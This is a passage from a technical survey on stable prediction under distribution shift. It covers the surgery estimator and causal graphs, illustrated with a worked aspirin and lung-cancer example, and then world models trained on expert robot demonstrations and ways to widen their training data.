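The Masked Growth Network, which Zmysłowski and colleagues built for the study, was the exception across all tumour sizes. It predicts the tumour's growth as a multiple of its last volume, as the simulator does, and prevents later treatments from influencing earlier predictions. It still overestimated the effect of radiotherapy. Its success shows that the simulator's records contain enough information to learn the treatment effects, at least for someone who already knows the form of the growth equation, which hospitals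 rarely know for a disease.

IGC-Net, OrthoGen and the frozen network were not among the thirteen models, so their contrast errors on this test are unknown. *CAETC* (2026) describes another demanding test, in which treatment is random from the start, so neither the patients' histories nor their later treatments resemble the training data. Both tests measure accuracy after training under a given policy. To find out whether the learned effects are also stable, one could train the same model at $\gamma = 0$ and at $\gamma = 10$ and compare the two versions' predicted differences between plans for the same tumours.

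## Using a causal graph when the reasons for actions were not recorded

The counterfactual Gaussian process and the networks that followed it require records that contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. When a reason is missing, a developer may still know which variables it influences, and that knowledge is sometimes enough to make a prediction stable. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) introduced a method based on this idea, called the *surgery estimator*.

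### The aspirin example

In their example, a hospital wants to predict whether a patient has lung cancer ($T$) from whether the patient has chest pain ($C$) and takes aspirin ($A$). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking ($K$) raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors often prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. The records omit smoking, and hospitals differ in how readily their doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers.

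A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In this example, the arrows are $K \to T$, $K \to A$, $T \to C$ and $A \to C$. A *selection diagram* adds a node $S$ with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between hospitals. Here the only such arrow is $S \to A$.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. Omitting an arrow from $S$ to $C$ means assuming that aspirin relieves pain equally well everywhere, and omitting one from $K$ to $C$ means assuming that smoking can affect chest pain only through lung cancer and aspirin.

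The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable:

$$P(K,T,A,C) = P(K)\,P(T \mid K)\,P(A \mid K)\,P(C \mid T, A).$$

The prescribing policy is the factor $P(A \mid K)$. The other three factors are the same in every hospital.

### Why no choice of features is stable

A prediction is stable if it is independent of $S$, and one can check this by following the paths between $S$ and $T$. A path through a chain of causes or a common cause carries information unless the model conditions on a variable in the middle. A *collider*, a variable where two arrows on the path meet, instead blocks the path unless the model conditions on it or on one of its effects.

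Aspirin is a collider on the path $S \to A \leftarrow K \to T$. Conditioning on it makes the prediction depend on the policy, for the same reason as with the beta blockers in the earlier meningitis example. A prescription becomes evidence about smoking, and what it indicates about smoking depends on the policy.

A model that uses only chest pain is also unstable. Aspirin affects chest pain, so conditioning on pain opens the same path. It also opens $S \to A \to C \leftarrow T$, so the absence of pain is weaker evidence against lung cancer in a hospital where many patients take a painkiller. The only stable feature set is the empty one, which gives every patient the average probability of lung cancer, $P(T)$.

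### Deleting the policy from the model

The surgery estimator keeps both features but removes the policy. It imagines that someone had set each patient's aspirin use to its recorded value without regard to smoking. Researchers write such an intervention as $\mathrm{do}(A)$. It deletes every arrow into $A$, and with them the factor $P(A \mid K)$. Summing what remains over the unrecorded $K$ gives

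$$\sum_K P(K)\,P(T \mid K)\,P(C \mid T,A) = P(T)\,P(C \mid T,A),$$

and dividing by the total over both values of $T$ turns this into a prediction:

$$P(T \mid C, \mathrm{do}(A)) = \frac{P(T)\,P(C \mid T,A)}{\sum_t P(t)\,P(C \mid t,A)}.$$

An ordinary model learns $P(T \mid A, C)$, which is proportional to $P(T \mid A)\,P(C \mid T,A)$. The surgery estimator differs only in having $P(T)$ in place of $P(T \mid A)$, so it uses aspirin to interpret the pain but not as a clue to smoking. The hospital can estimate both $P(T)$ and $P(C \mid T,A)$ without knowing who smokes.

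Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients smoke, and that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain, and aspirin halves both figures. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and hospital 2 gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers.

| Patient | Ordinary model, hospital 1 | Ordinary model, hospital 2 | Surgery estimator, either hospital |
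|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, pain | 58% | 39% | 50% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 19% | 10% | 14% |
| No aspirin, pain | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| No aspirin, no pain | 4% | 8% | 6% |

Among patients without pain, the surgery estimator gives a higher probability of cancer to those on aspirin, because the drug may have hidden their pain. This does not mean that aspirin causes cancer, and the estimator does not show whether a patient should take it.

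The ordinary model trained at hospital 1 has a mean squared error of 0.132 there and 0.135 at hospital 2. The surgery estimator's errors are 0.135 and 0.125, so it is slightly less accurate at hospital 1, as stable models usually are, but more accurate at hospital 2. Predicting the average of 20% for everyone has an error of 0.160 at both hospitals, so in this example surgery recovers much of the information that selecting only stable features would discard.

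### The algorithm and its failures

For larger problems, the method has four steps:

1. Draw the graph and mark the *mutable* variables, whose mechanisms may change.
2. Choose a set of the other features, and write down the distribution of the target given these features when an intervention sets every mutable variable.
3. Check whether the recorded data determine this distribution. An established procedure, the ID algorithm, either returns a formula that contains only recorded variables or reports that none exists.
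4. Fit the formula with any kind of model and measure its error on held-out data from the training environment. Repeat this for every other set of features and keep the best result.

The search covers all subsets, so 20 features that are not mutable require over a million checks.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable. This is because the intervention removes every arrow into the mutable variables, including those from $S$, so no path from $S$ to the target remains. They also prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that if it fails, no stable predictor of this kind exists. Both proofs assume that the graph is correct.

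The algorithm fails on the earlier example, in which unrecorded severity influenced both the treatment and the risk of death. In that example the treatment affects the target directly, and hospitals where the treatment has different true effects could have identical records. In the aspirin example, by contrast, the drug does not affect whether the patient has cancer.

The severity problem becomes solvable if the treatment $M$ affects death only through a recorded marker $Z$, and severity influences $Z$ only by way of the treatment. The stable prediction is then

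$$P(T \mid Z, \mathrm{do}(M)) = \sum_m P(T \mid m, Z)\,P(m).$$

Averaging over the treatments restores the true mix of mild and severe cases. Researchers call a causal graph that permits this a *front-door* graph. Its conditions are hard to meet because severe illness usually changes a patient's markers whatever the treatment.

The algorithm can also handle a target whose own mechanism changes, for example if lung cancer is more common in some towns. No set of features is stable in that case, not even the empty set, so the algorithm intervenes on $T$ as well and keeps only $P(C \mid T,A)$. For a yes-or-no target, this is equivalent to assuming that half of all patients have the disease. In the invented example, the prediction for a patient with aspirin and pain rises from 50% to 80%. The ranking of patients does not change, but a doctor would have to adjust for the local rate of lung cancer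 before reading the result as a probability.

### Three levels of stable distribution

In their paper on shift-stable distributions, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort stable predictors into three levels by how precisely each predictor can remove an unreliable relationship.

| Level | Distribution | What it can remove | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $P(T \mid Z)$ | Whole features, with any stable information they carry | A stable set of recorded features |
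| Interventional | $P(T \mid Z, \mathrm{do}(W))$ | All arrows into a variable | A graph from which the data determine the distribution |
| Counterfactual | $P(T \mid Z(w))$ | A single arrow into a variable | The same, plus the form of the equations |

One can rewrite any stable conditional distribution as an interventional one, and any stable interventional distribution as a counterfactual one. A failed search for stable features therefore doesn't rule out a stable interventional or counterfactual predictor.

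Subbaswamy and Saria's meningitis example shows how the counterfactual level works. Meningitis lowers blood pressure, and so do the beta blockers that some patients take. The method subtracts the drug's estimated effect from each patient's reading to estimate what their blood pressure would have been without the drug, then predicts meningitis from the adjusted value. This requires the effects of meningitis and the drug on blood pressure to be additive. If beta blockers lowered blood pressure more in patients with meningitis, the same correction would not work for every patient.

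They tested the method on 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that disturbs blood clotting. To create a shift, they removed about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment look like a sign of sepsis. They compared the models by area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the sepsis cases with fewer false alarms. On data with the same distortion, the ordinary model scored 0.45 and the counterfactual model 0.38. On undistorted data, the counterfactual model did better, scoring 0.30 against 0.24.

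The researchers had created this shift themselves, so they knew which relationship to remove. In a separate simulation, they added noise to the counterfactual values. With enough noise, the counterfactual model did worse at the new hospital than a model that also used the unstable features.

### Simulated hospitals and rented bicycles

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the surgery estimator by simulating the aspirin example with continuous variables and linear equations, varying how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. They compared the estimator against least squares on all features and against causal transfer learning, a 2018 method that searches several training environments for a stable set of features.

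In 500 repetitions with 100 test environments each, only the surgery estimator was consistently stable, although it trained on one environment and the other methods trained on ten. Causal transfer learning kept every feature in 70% of the repetitions, even though the only stable feature set was the empty set. When the researchers instead varied the effect of smoking on cancer, the surgery estimator was again the only consistently stable method.

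These conditions favored surgery because it used the correct graph and the shifts were very large. The coefficient ranged from −100 to 100 in the test environments, while its training values came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Least squares was more accurate when the coefficient was close to its training values.

For a test on real data, they used the bicycle rentals described earlier. The true graph is unknown, so they proposed one in which unrecorded seasonal factors affect both rentals and weather, and the mechanisms behind humidity, temperature and wind speed vary between seasons. They trained each method on three seasons of one year and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the mean squared errors.

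| Test season | Least squares | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
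| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases, and anchor regression had or tied for the lowest in the other five. Surgery's average error was 34.7, slightly worse than 33.9 for least squares. Surgery is meant to limit the worst-case error, but it had the largest error in the table, 54.8 in the third season of year 2.

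The likely reason is that the proposed graph was wrong. In their paper on shift-stable distributions, Subbaswamy and colleagues report that the same estimator performed very erratically when they split the data by month. They concluded that the graph might not hold, and suspected that the relationship between weather and rentals had changed, which the graph did not allow for.

### When stability gives the smallest worst-case loss

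If the graph is right, stability can guarantee a form of robustness. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all environments that the selection diagram allows, which differ only in the mechanisms of the mutable variables. With $X$ for all the recorded features, the predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error solves

$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q \in \Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(T - f(X))^2\big].$$

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the surgery estimator based on all the features solves this problem if the data determine its formula and either of two conditions holds. The first is that the formula reduces to ordinary prediction from some subset of the features. The second is that the formula does not depend on the values of the mutable variables, as in the front-door graph.

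The proof compares the surgery estimator with an arbitrary predictor. For any environment, one can construct another in which the mutable variables have the same frequencies but no longer depend on anything else. The surgery estimator has the lowest possible error in this second environment, so the other predictor's error there is at least as large. Under either condition, the surgery estimator's error is the same in both environments. The other predictor's worst error therefore can't be smaller than the surgery estimator's.

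The aspirin example meets neither condition, because the prediction for a patient without pain depends on whether they take aspirin. With the invented numbers, the surgery estimator still has the smallest worst-case error, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Its error is highest, at 0.143, in a hospital that gives everyone aspirin. No predictor can do better there, because aspirin use is no longer evidence of who smokes. When neither condition holds, a weaker theorem still applies: the surgery estimator is the best of the conditional and interventional predictors that one can move between environments without adjustment.

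The *stable blanket* is a particular set of features whose relationship to the target does not change. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives conditions under which predicting from the stable blanket has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor. It also shows that choosing between predictors by their error in the training environment, as the last step of the surgery algorithm does, can lead to a larger worst-case error. In its example, this rule selects a predictor with a worst-case error of 3/4, while the stable blanket would give 2/3.

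### Does robustness require a causal model?

The theorems above start from a causal graph and derive robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result in the opposite direction. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is again the gap between its performance and the best possible, here measured in expected payoff. When the environment changes, the agent is told what changed and can respond with a new decision rule.

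If the agent has no regret after any of a large set of changes, one can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff from its decision rules. If its regret is small, one can reconstruct an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, though weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, one can use a good enough causal model to find decisions with low regret.

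The proof recovers this information from the points at which the agent's answer changes. Suppose an agent has to state whether a patient has lung cancer and earns 1 for a correct answer. The true rate is 20%, so without further information it answers "no". It then learns that someone has given cancer to a randomly chosen share $q$ of patients, which raises the rate to $q + (1-q) \times 0.2$. An optimal agent switches to "yes" when this rate reaches one half, at $q = 0.375$, and an observer can calculate the original 20% from that value of $q$.

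The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision must not influence the payoff by changing the environment. This allows diagnosis but excludes treatment.
- At least one possible change must alter the best decision.
- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable, including those it can't observe, and with random mixtures of these interventions.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely tuned exceptions.

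Telling the agent what has changed is not a restriction, because an agent that copes without this information could simply ignore it.

Low regret after every change is a much stronger requirement than steady performance. A model that gives every patient the same risk is steady, but the theorem does not apply to it because a better model exists at each hospital. Also, a developer who worries only about prescribing policies needs a model that withstands changes to just one variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model.

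Later work removes some of these assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as in treatment and robotics. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds on the original theorem and still assumes that the agent's actions do not affect its environment.

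*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies new goals instead of new environments. It proves that an agent that can reliably achieve many-step goals in one fully observed environment must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need to learn this. Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments, because an agent planning for a new goal needs to know how its actions change the state, but not which of two variables in the same state causes the other.

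*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well only on average. Without further assumptions, one can recover the effects of such an agent's actions but not counterfactuals.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that is not told which environment it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent's memory must distinguish them. In the aspirin example, a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 50% should order one for a patient with aspirin and pain at hospital 1, where the probability is 58%, but not at hospital 2, where it is 39%. A model that receives only these two features can't make the right decision at both hospitals. It would also need evidence of the local policy, such as earlier cases from the same hospital.

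### When nobody knows the graph

The main objection to graph-based methods is that developers rarely know the graph, and the bicycle test shows the harm a wrong guess can do. Butler and colleagues accept that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, but argue that even coarse knowledge helps. For example, if hospitals differ in how a disease produces a symptom, perhaps because they use different scanners, a model should not rely on that symptom to detect the disease.

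Data from a single environment usually isn't enough to determine the causal graph. As Richens and Everitt point out, a learner can know the joint distribution of a feature and a label perfectly without knowing which causes the other. Adapting to shifts in either of them therefore implicitly requires causal discovery. The learner can do this with additional assumptions or, in principle, with unlabelled data from the new environment.

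With several training environments, one can instead search for relationships that hold in all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states conditions under which such a search recovers the causal predictor. The conditions include that the relationship is linear, that the data record all the relevant causes, and that the causal predictor's error is equally large in every environment. The aspirin example violates the second condition because the records omit smoking.

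The search also takes a lot of computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) shows that it is computationally hard to decide whether a useful invariant set of features exists, even when all the variables are normally distributed. A stricter definition of invariance does not make the problem easier.

Neural networks can learn new features instead of choosing among the recorded ones. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a way to do this without a graph, and proves that the method's best solution is invariant. The proof assumes that the network can express a representation that is both invariant and sufficient for prediction, and that training finds the global optimum. The first assumption may not hold when the reasons for actions are unrecorded.

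Knowing the graph may also matter less for a change of policy than for other shifts. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models that predict how a multi-agent environment will evolve, some with the correct causal graph and some without it. The graph made no difference when only the agents' policy changed, which fits the conditions given earlier under which a model's parameters do not depend on the policy. It helped most when the joint state of the environment shifted, and it limited errors when the models could observe only part of the environment. The study also found that learning a reliable causal structure from raw sensor readings with few interventions was infeasible in practice.

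## World models trained on expert behaviour

A *world model* predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Engineers use such models as simulators, so that a robot can compare plans or practise a task without moving. Giving the model the action as an input often fails to prevent the averaging over actions that made asthma look protective, because the experts who supply the training data rarely vary what they do. Engineers can remedy this by changing the data-collection policy, which hospitals mostly cannot do.

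### How a world model becomes a predictor of the expert

Suppose a robot reaches a junction where turning left and turning right lead to different rooms, and the expert turns right in 99% of the recordings. One model learns where each turn leads. Another gives the right-hand room a probability of 99% whichever way the robot turns. Both fit the recordings almost equally well, but if a planner uses the second model to evaluate a left turn, the model will still predict the right-hand room.

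Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, express this failure as a formula. If $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the true probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a model that ignores the action learns

$$T^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

This has the same form as the risk under current care in the pneumonia study, with the expert's policy $\pi$ as the weights. The model forecasts what happens next when the expert is in control. It is therefore unreliable for evaluating anyone else's plan, because it will predict that a bad plan leads where the expert would have gone. Bateman and colleagues show this happening with a video model in a task where a robot arm pushes a block. The model generated a scene in which the task was closer to completion, instead of showing the effect of the commanded action.

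### How much the data reveal about actions

Bateman and colleagues score a model by how much its predictions improve when it knows the action:

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \hat p(s' \mid s, a) - \log_2 \hat p_\pi(s' \mid s)\big].$$

Here $\hat p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the model's prediction for the action taken, and $\hat p_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is its average prediction over the actions that the policy $\pi$ might have taken. The two are identical for a model that ignores the action, so such a model scores zero.

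They prove that this score cannot exceed the *mutual information* $I(A; S' \mid S)$ between the action and the next state, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state when the current state is already known. The proof uses Bayes' rule to infer from the model how likely each action is to have led to the observed outcome. The gap between the mutual information and the score measures how far these inferred probabilities are from the true ones, and this distance is never negative.

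The room the robot ends up in after the junction shows which way it turned. The mutual information therefore equals the entropy of the expert's choice, which is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ if the expert turns right with probability $p$.

| Right and left turns | Left turns in 1,000 recordings | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 500 | 1 bit |
| 90% and 10% | 100 | 0.47 bits |
| 99% and 1% | 10 | 0.08 bits |
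| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 bits |

Bateman and colleagues conclude that training on expert data severely limits what any model can express about actions. The theorem is narrower, because it evaluates the model and the data under the same states and the same policy. A model that predicts exactly where both turns lead would score only 0.08 bits on the 99/1 recordings but a full bit on 50/50 recordings. A low maximum score on the expert's data therefore doesn't prove that the model will fail on other data.

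The mutual information shows how strongly training encourages a model to use the action. In the 99/1 recordings, a model that ignores the action is only 0.08 bits per prediction worse than a perfect one, and other errors can easily hide such a small difference. More recordings provide more evidence, but it takes about 12 times as many 99/1 recordings as 50/50 recordings to get the same amount of information about the action. If the expert always turns right, no number of recordings is enough.

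### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

The AnyGoal benchmark tests models on unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. Nam and colleagues took four simulated tasks often used to train world models and changed their goals. In one task, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. When the robot is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves towards it. In the variant Avoid-T, the robot must steer around the block. The training data include such positions and such movements, but rarely together.

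The benchmark has eight variants with 400 episodes each. For every variant, the researchers checked that each factor, such as the position of the robot or the block, stayed within its range in the training data. They also required at least 95% of cases to fall in regions that the training data covered reasonably well for that factor.

A model that works from camera images could fail because it misreads an unfamiliar scene. To rule this out, Nam and colleagues also trained three models that received the true state, such as exact positions, instead of images. When the new goal only required moving through free space, these models planned at least as well as on the original task. When it required contact with an object, they always planned worse, and their prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the original task.

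Nam and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a robot's next position in free space depends on its current position and the command, not on where the block is. A model that has learned this relationship can reuse it in new combinations. During contact, the effect of a command depends on how the robot and the block touch, so predicting a new combination can require information missing from the training data. The data therefore do not need to cover every combination if they cover the few variables that matter for each part of the prediction.

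The tests do not show how much of the increase in error comes from the expert's habits, because Nam and colleagues trained the models only on the original tasks. A model trained on the variants would have shown how much harder the variants' physics is to predict.

They looked for the habits more directly with a measure of *action sensitivity*, which is how much a prediction changes when only the action changes. For a state $s$ with recorded action $a$, they replace $a$ with each action $a'$ from a fixed set $\mathcal A$ and average the changes:

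$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal A} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert.$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. In all four environments, sensitivity was lower where the goal left the expert little choice of action, as one would expect from models that partly predict the expert. In Push-T, for instance, it was lower where the robot was approaching the block. But low sensitivity isn't always a mistake, since a robot pressed against a wall stays put under many different commands. Sensitivity therefore needs to be compared with the true effects of the actions.

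Accurate prediction did not guarantee good planning either. In one variant, a robot moves between two rooms by a new route, but every camera image looks like one from training. All types of model had lower prediction errors on this variant than on the original task, yet the image-based models planned worse. A planner compares predicted states with the goal, so it can choose poor actions if the model's internal representation distorts the distance between a state and the goal.

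### Robot video models given non-expert actions

Larger models have the same problem. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that generate video of a robot from a starting image and a sequence of commands. They trained each on expert demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They then gave each model 1,750 command sequences, and ran every sequence in the simulator from the same starting state to find out what would really happen.

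Some sequences came from the expert, and the rest were of four kinds: expert actions transferred to a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions chosen by a learned controller, and a broad sample of whatever the robot could physically do. The researchers scored each video by estimating the positions and rotations of the robot's hands and comparing them with those in the simulator. On the simulator's own videos, this estimate was accurate to about 3 millimetres. They gave a fixed penalty to any video in which the arm broke up or disappeared.

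All six models did worse on non-expert actions. The combined error rose by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, or 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres without the penalty. The share of visually broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some videos looked plausible but showed a movement that nobody had commanded. These errors are more dangerous than visibly broken videos for someone using the model as a simulator, because they can't be detected from the video alone.

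Training on a wider range of actions reduced the combined error of every model, by between 19% and 48%. The added training data contained the same four kinds of non-expert action as the test. The result therefore shows that it helps to cover the kinds of action a user will ask about, but not that the models would predict accurately for kinds missing from their training data.

The researchers then built their own model, WorldSync, which also changes the training objective. One added objective uses pairs of recordings that start from the same scene but continue with different actions. The model has to predict the difference between the two outcomes, so it cannot do well by generating the same likely future for both. The other trains the model's internal features to predict how the robot's hands will move. In a comparison on ten tasks, wider data alone reduced the combined error from 3.5 to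 2.6 centimetres, and adding the two objectives reduced it to 1.9.

They also used WorldSync to improve the controllers of real robots on four tasks, such as stacking cups and packing a box. Each controller practised in the world model and then attempted its task 25 times. The controllers succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts before practice, 78 after practising in WorldSync, and 61 after practising in CtrlWorld, an existing model trained on expert data. The two models differ in design as well as training data, so wider data may explain only part of WorldSync's advantage over CtrlWorld.

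### Adding noise to the expert's actions

The cheapest way to widen the data is to let the expert carry on as usual but add a small random disturbance to each action. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, tested this with a measure that compares a model's response to an action with the true response. Let $f(s, a)$ be the true outcome of action $a$, $\hat f(s,a)$ the model's prediction, and $\delta$ a small change to the action. Then

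$$\Delta = f(s, a+\delta) - f(s, a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \hat f(s, a+\delta) - \hat f(s,a), \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

Suppose the change really moves the robot's hand by 2 centimetres. A model that predicts no movement has an error of 1, and one that predicts 1 centimetre in the right direction has an error of 0.5. A model that exaggerates the effect also scores poorly, whereas under the AnyGoal measure it would have counted as more sensitive. As with the contrast error for tumour treatments, a mistake that affects both predictions equally cancels out.

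Gaggar and colleagues started from TD-MPC2, an existing world model, and retrained only the part that predicts how states change. They did this separately on three datasets of 100,000 interactions each. The first contained only expert behaviour, the second added noise to expert behaviour, and the third covered the workspace in a uniform grid. They tested the resulting models on pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box.

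The models trained with and without noise predicted states about equally well, but with noise the error in the predicted effects of actions was about 16% lower for pushing and 48% lower for inserting the peg. The uniform grid gave the worst results on both measures, probably because it spread the 100,000 interactions too thinly. The data therefore need to be varied and to cover the situations in which someone will use the model.

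The evidence comes from only two simulated tasks. The test also suited the remedy, because it changed actions slightly and followed the effects for five steps, much as the added noise had done in training. Adding noise to an expert's right turn may never produce a left turn. Engineers also cannot easily use the test's measure on a physical robot, because they would have to return the robot to exactly the same state to try another action.

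More random behaviour can also help models that learn from video without any record of the actions. These *latent action models* compare consecutive frames and summarise what changed in a short code, which is meant to correspond to the action. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version, in which the code captures whatever varies most between frames. That may be the robot's own movement or someone walking past. If the robot's actions are predictable from the current frame, the model can predict their effects from that frame too, so the code doesn't need to represent them. According to this analysis, recordings with less predictable actions are therefore better for training.

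### Choosing which actions to try

Instead of adding noise everywhere, a robot can look for the actions about which its data reveal least. Bateman and colleagues developed an algorithm for this called Action Influence Maximization. It rewards a transition from state $s$ to $s'$ through action $a$ by

$$r = \underbrace{\log_2 q(a \mid s, s') - \log_2 \beta(a \mid s)}_{\text{informative action}} + \underbrace{\log_2 \rho(s) - \log_2 d(s)}_{\text{neglected state}}.$$

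In the first part, $\beta$ is the probability of the action in the data so far, and $q$ is its probability given the outcome. At the junction, a left turn has a probability of 1% beforehand and 100% once the robot is in the left-hand room, so its reward is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. The reward for a right turn is only 0.01 bits. A rare action with no visible effect gets no reward, because the outcome does not show that it was taken. The second part rewards states that are rarer in the data ($d$) than in a target distribution ($\rho$).

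The algorithm fits this reward to the existing data, trains a controller to maximise it while staying fairly close to earlier behaviour, collects new episodes, and repeats. In Push-T, Bateman and colleagues started with about 3,000 expert demonstrations and collected 500 more episodes over five rounds. A model trained on these 3,500 episodes predicted the position of the robot's hand as accurately as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

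That figure applies to the hand in test episodes from a controller that imitates the expert. When the test controller instead pushed the block away from the target, the model trained on the same 3,500 episodes only came close to matching one trained on 19,000 expert episodes. A longer test also scored the block. Each score below is the share of pixels that a model predicted correctly for the hand or the block, whichever was lower. The *recovery* data come from a controller that alternates between random movement and expert behaviour, so the expert repeatedly has to recover from a bad position.

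| Training episodes | Imitating the expert | Imitation with mistakes | Pushing the block away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.203 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert, 500 actively collected | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.165 |
| 3,000 expert, 500 recovery | 0.215 | 0.406 | 0.169 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.226 |
| 3,000 recovery, 500 actively collected | 0.361 | 0.459 | 0.223 |

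Active collection clearly helped with the controller that imitates the expert, but 300,000 expert episodes remained slightly better with the other two. The recovery-data result may be the most practical. A model trained on 3,000 recovery episodes, with no special algorithm, scored higher than one trained on 300,000 expert episodes in all three columns, although the margins of error overlap in the last two.

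The results also leave open why active collection works. When Bateman and colleagues removed the reward for informative actions and kept only the reward for neglected states, the scores were 0.344, 0.416 and 0.192, which matched or beat those with the full reward. Human judges tended to prefer the videos from the version that rewarded only informative actions, but the margins of error were wide. The mutual information bound motivated the method, but much of the gain may come from exploring near the expert's usual path. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

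### When more demonstrations are enough

Another experiment by Bateman and colleagues shows that a world model trained only on expert data can learn to follow the actions it is given. The experiment used Four Rooms, where an agent moves through a small grid of rooms by turning or stepping forward. After training on 150 expert trajectories, the model almost always predicted the expert's likely move, whatever action it was given. After training on 300,000 trajectories from the same expert, it followed the given actions almost perfectly.

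This fits the earlier calculation. The experts in Four Rooms chose their actions with a little randomness, so each trajectory contained some information about the alternatives, and there were 2,000 times as many trajectories. The environment is also small enough that rare actions eventually occur in almost every position.

In Push-T, which has continuous movements and far more possible situations, training on a hundred times as many expert episodes raised the score for imitating the expert by only about 10%. As the amount of training data grew, models trained on data from different policies levelled off at different degrees of control. Whether more demonstrations will solve the problem thus depends on how random the expert is and how many distinct situations there are. Bateman and colleagues suggest that even the largest video models may still be in the same position as the model trained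 on 150 trajectories, but they did not test any of these larger models.

### Failed attempts

Many robotics teams already have recordings of failed attempts, which contain actions that an expert would avoid. Bateman and colleagues doubt that these recordings are enough, because a controller in training passes through many stages from clumsy to skilled, and a batch of failures covers only one of them. In their table, adding 500 recovery episodes to the expert data raised every score only slightly. The wider data for the six video models included rollouts of a learned controller, some of which failed, but no experiment measured the benefit of the failures alone.

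How useful a controller's attempts are for training also depends on how varied its behaviour is. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) compares an earlier and a later version of the same robot controllers. The two had similar average success rates, but given many tries, the earlier version succeeded at least once from more starting positions. The paper uses all of each version's attempts, successful or not, to train a model that ranks possible actions. On two tasks, the model trained on the earlier version's attempts ranked 53% and 59% of pairs correctly, against 52% and 55% for the model trained on the later version's. Guessing would give 50%, so the gains are small, but they suggest that a controller trained until it always does the same thing is a poor source of training data.

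### Reweighting existing data

If collecting new data is too expensive, one can reweight the old data by inverse probability, as in the clinical models. At the junction, each rare left turn would count about 100 times. However, a world model has to predict what happens under many future policies, and each would need different weights.

GALILEO, a method from 2022 that Chen and colleagues introduced in their paper with the simulated ball, prepares for the least favourable policy:

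$$\min_M \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho^\beta}\big[\ell_M(s,a)\big].$$

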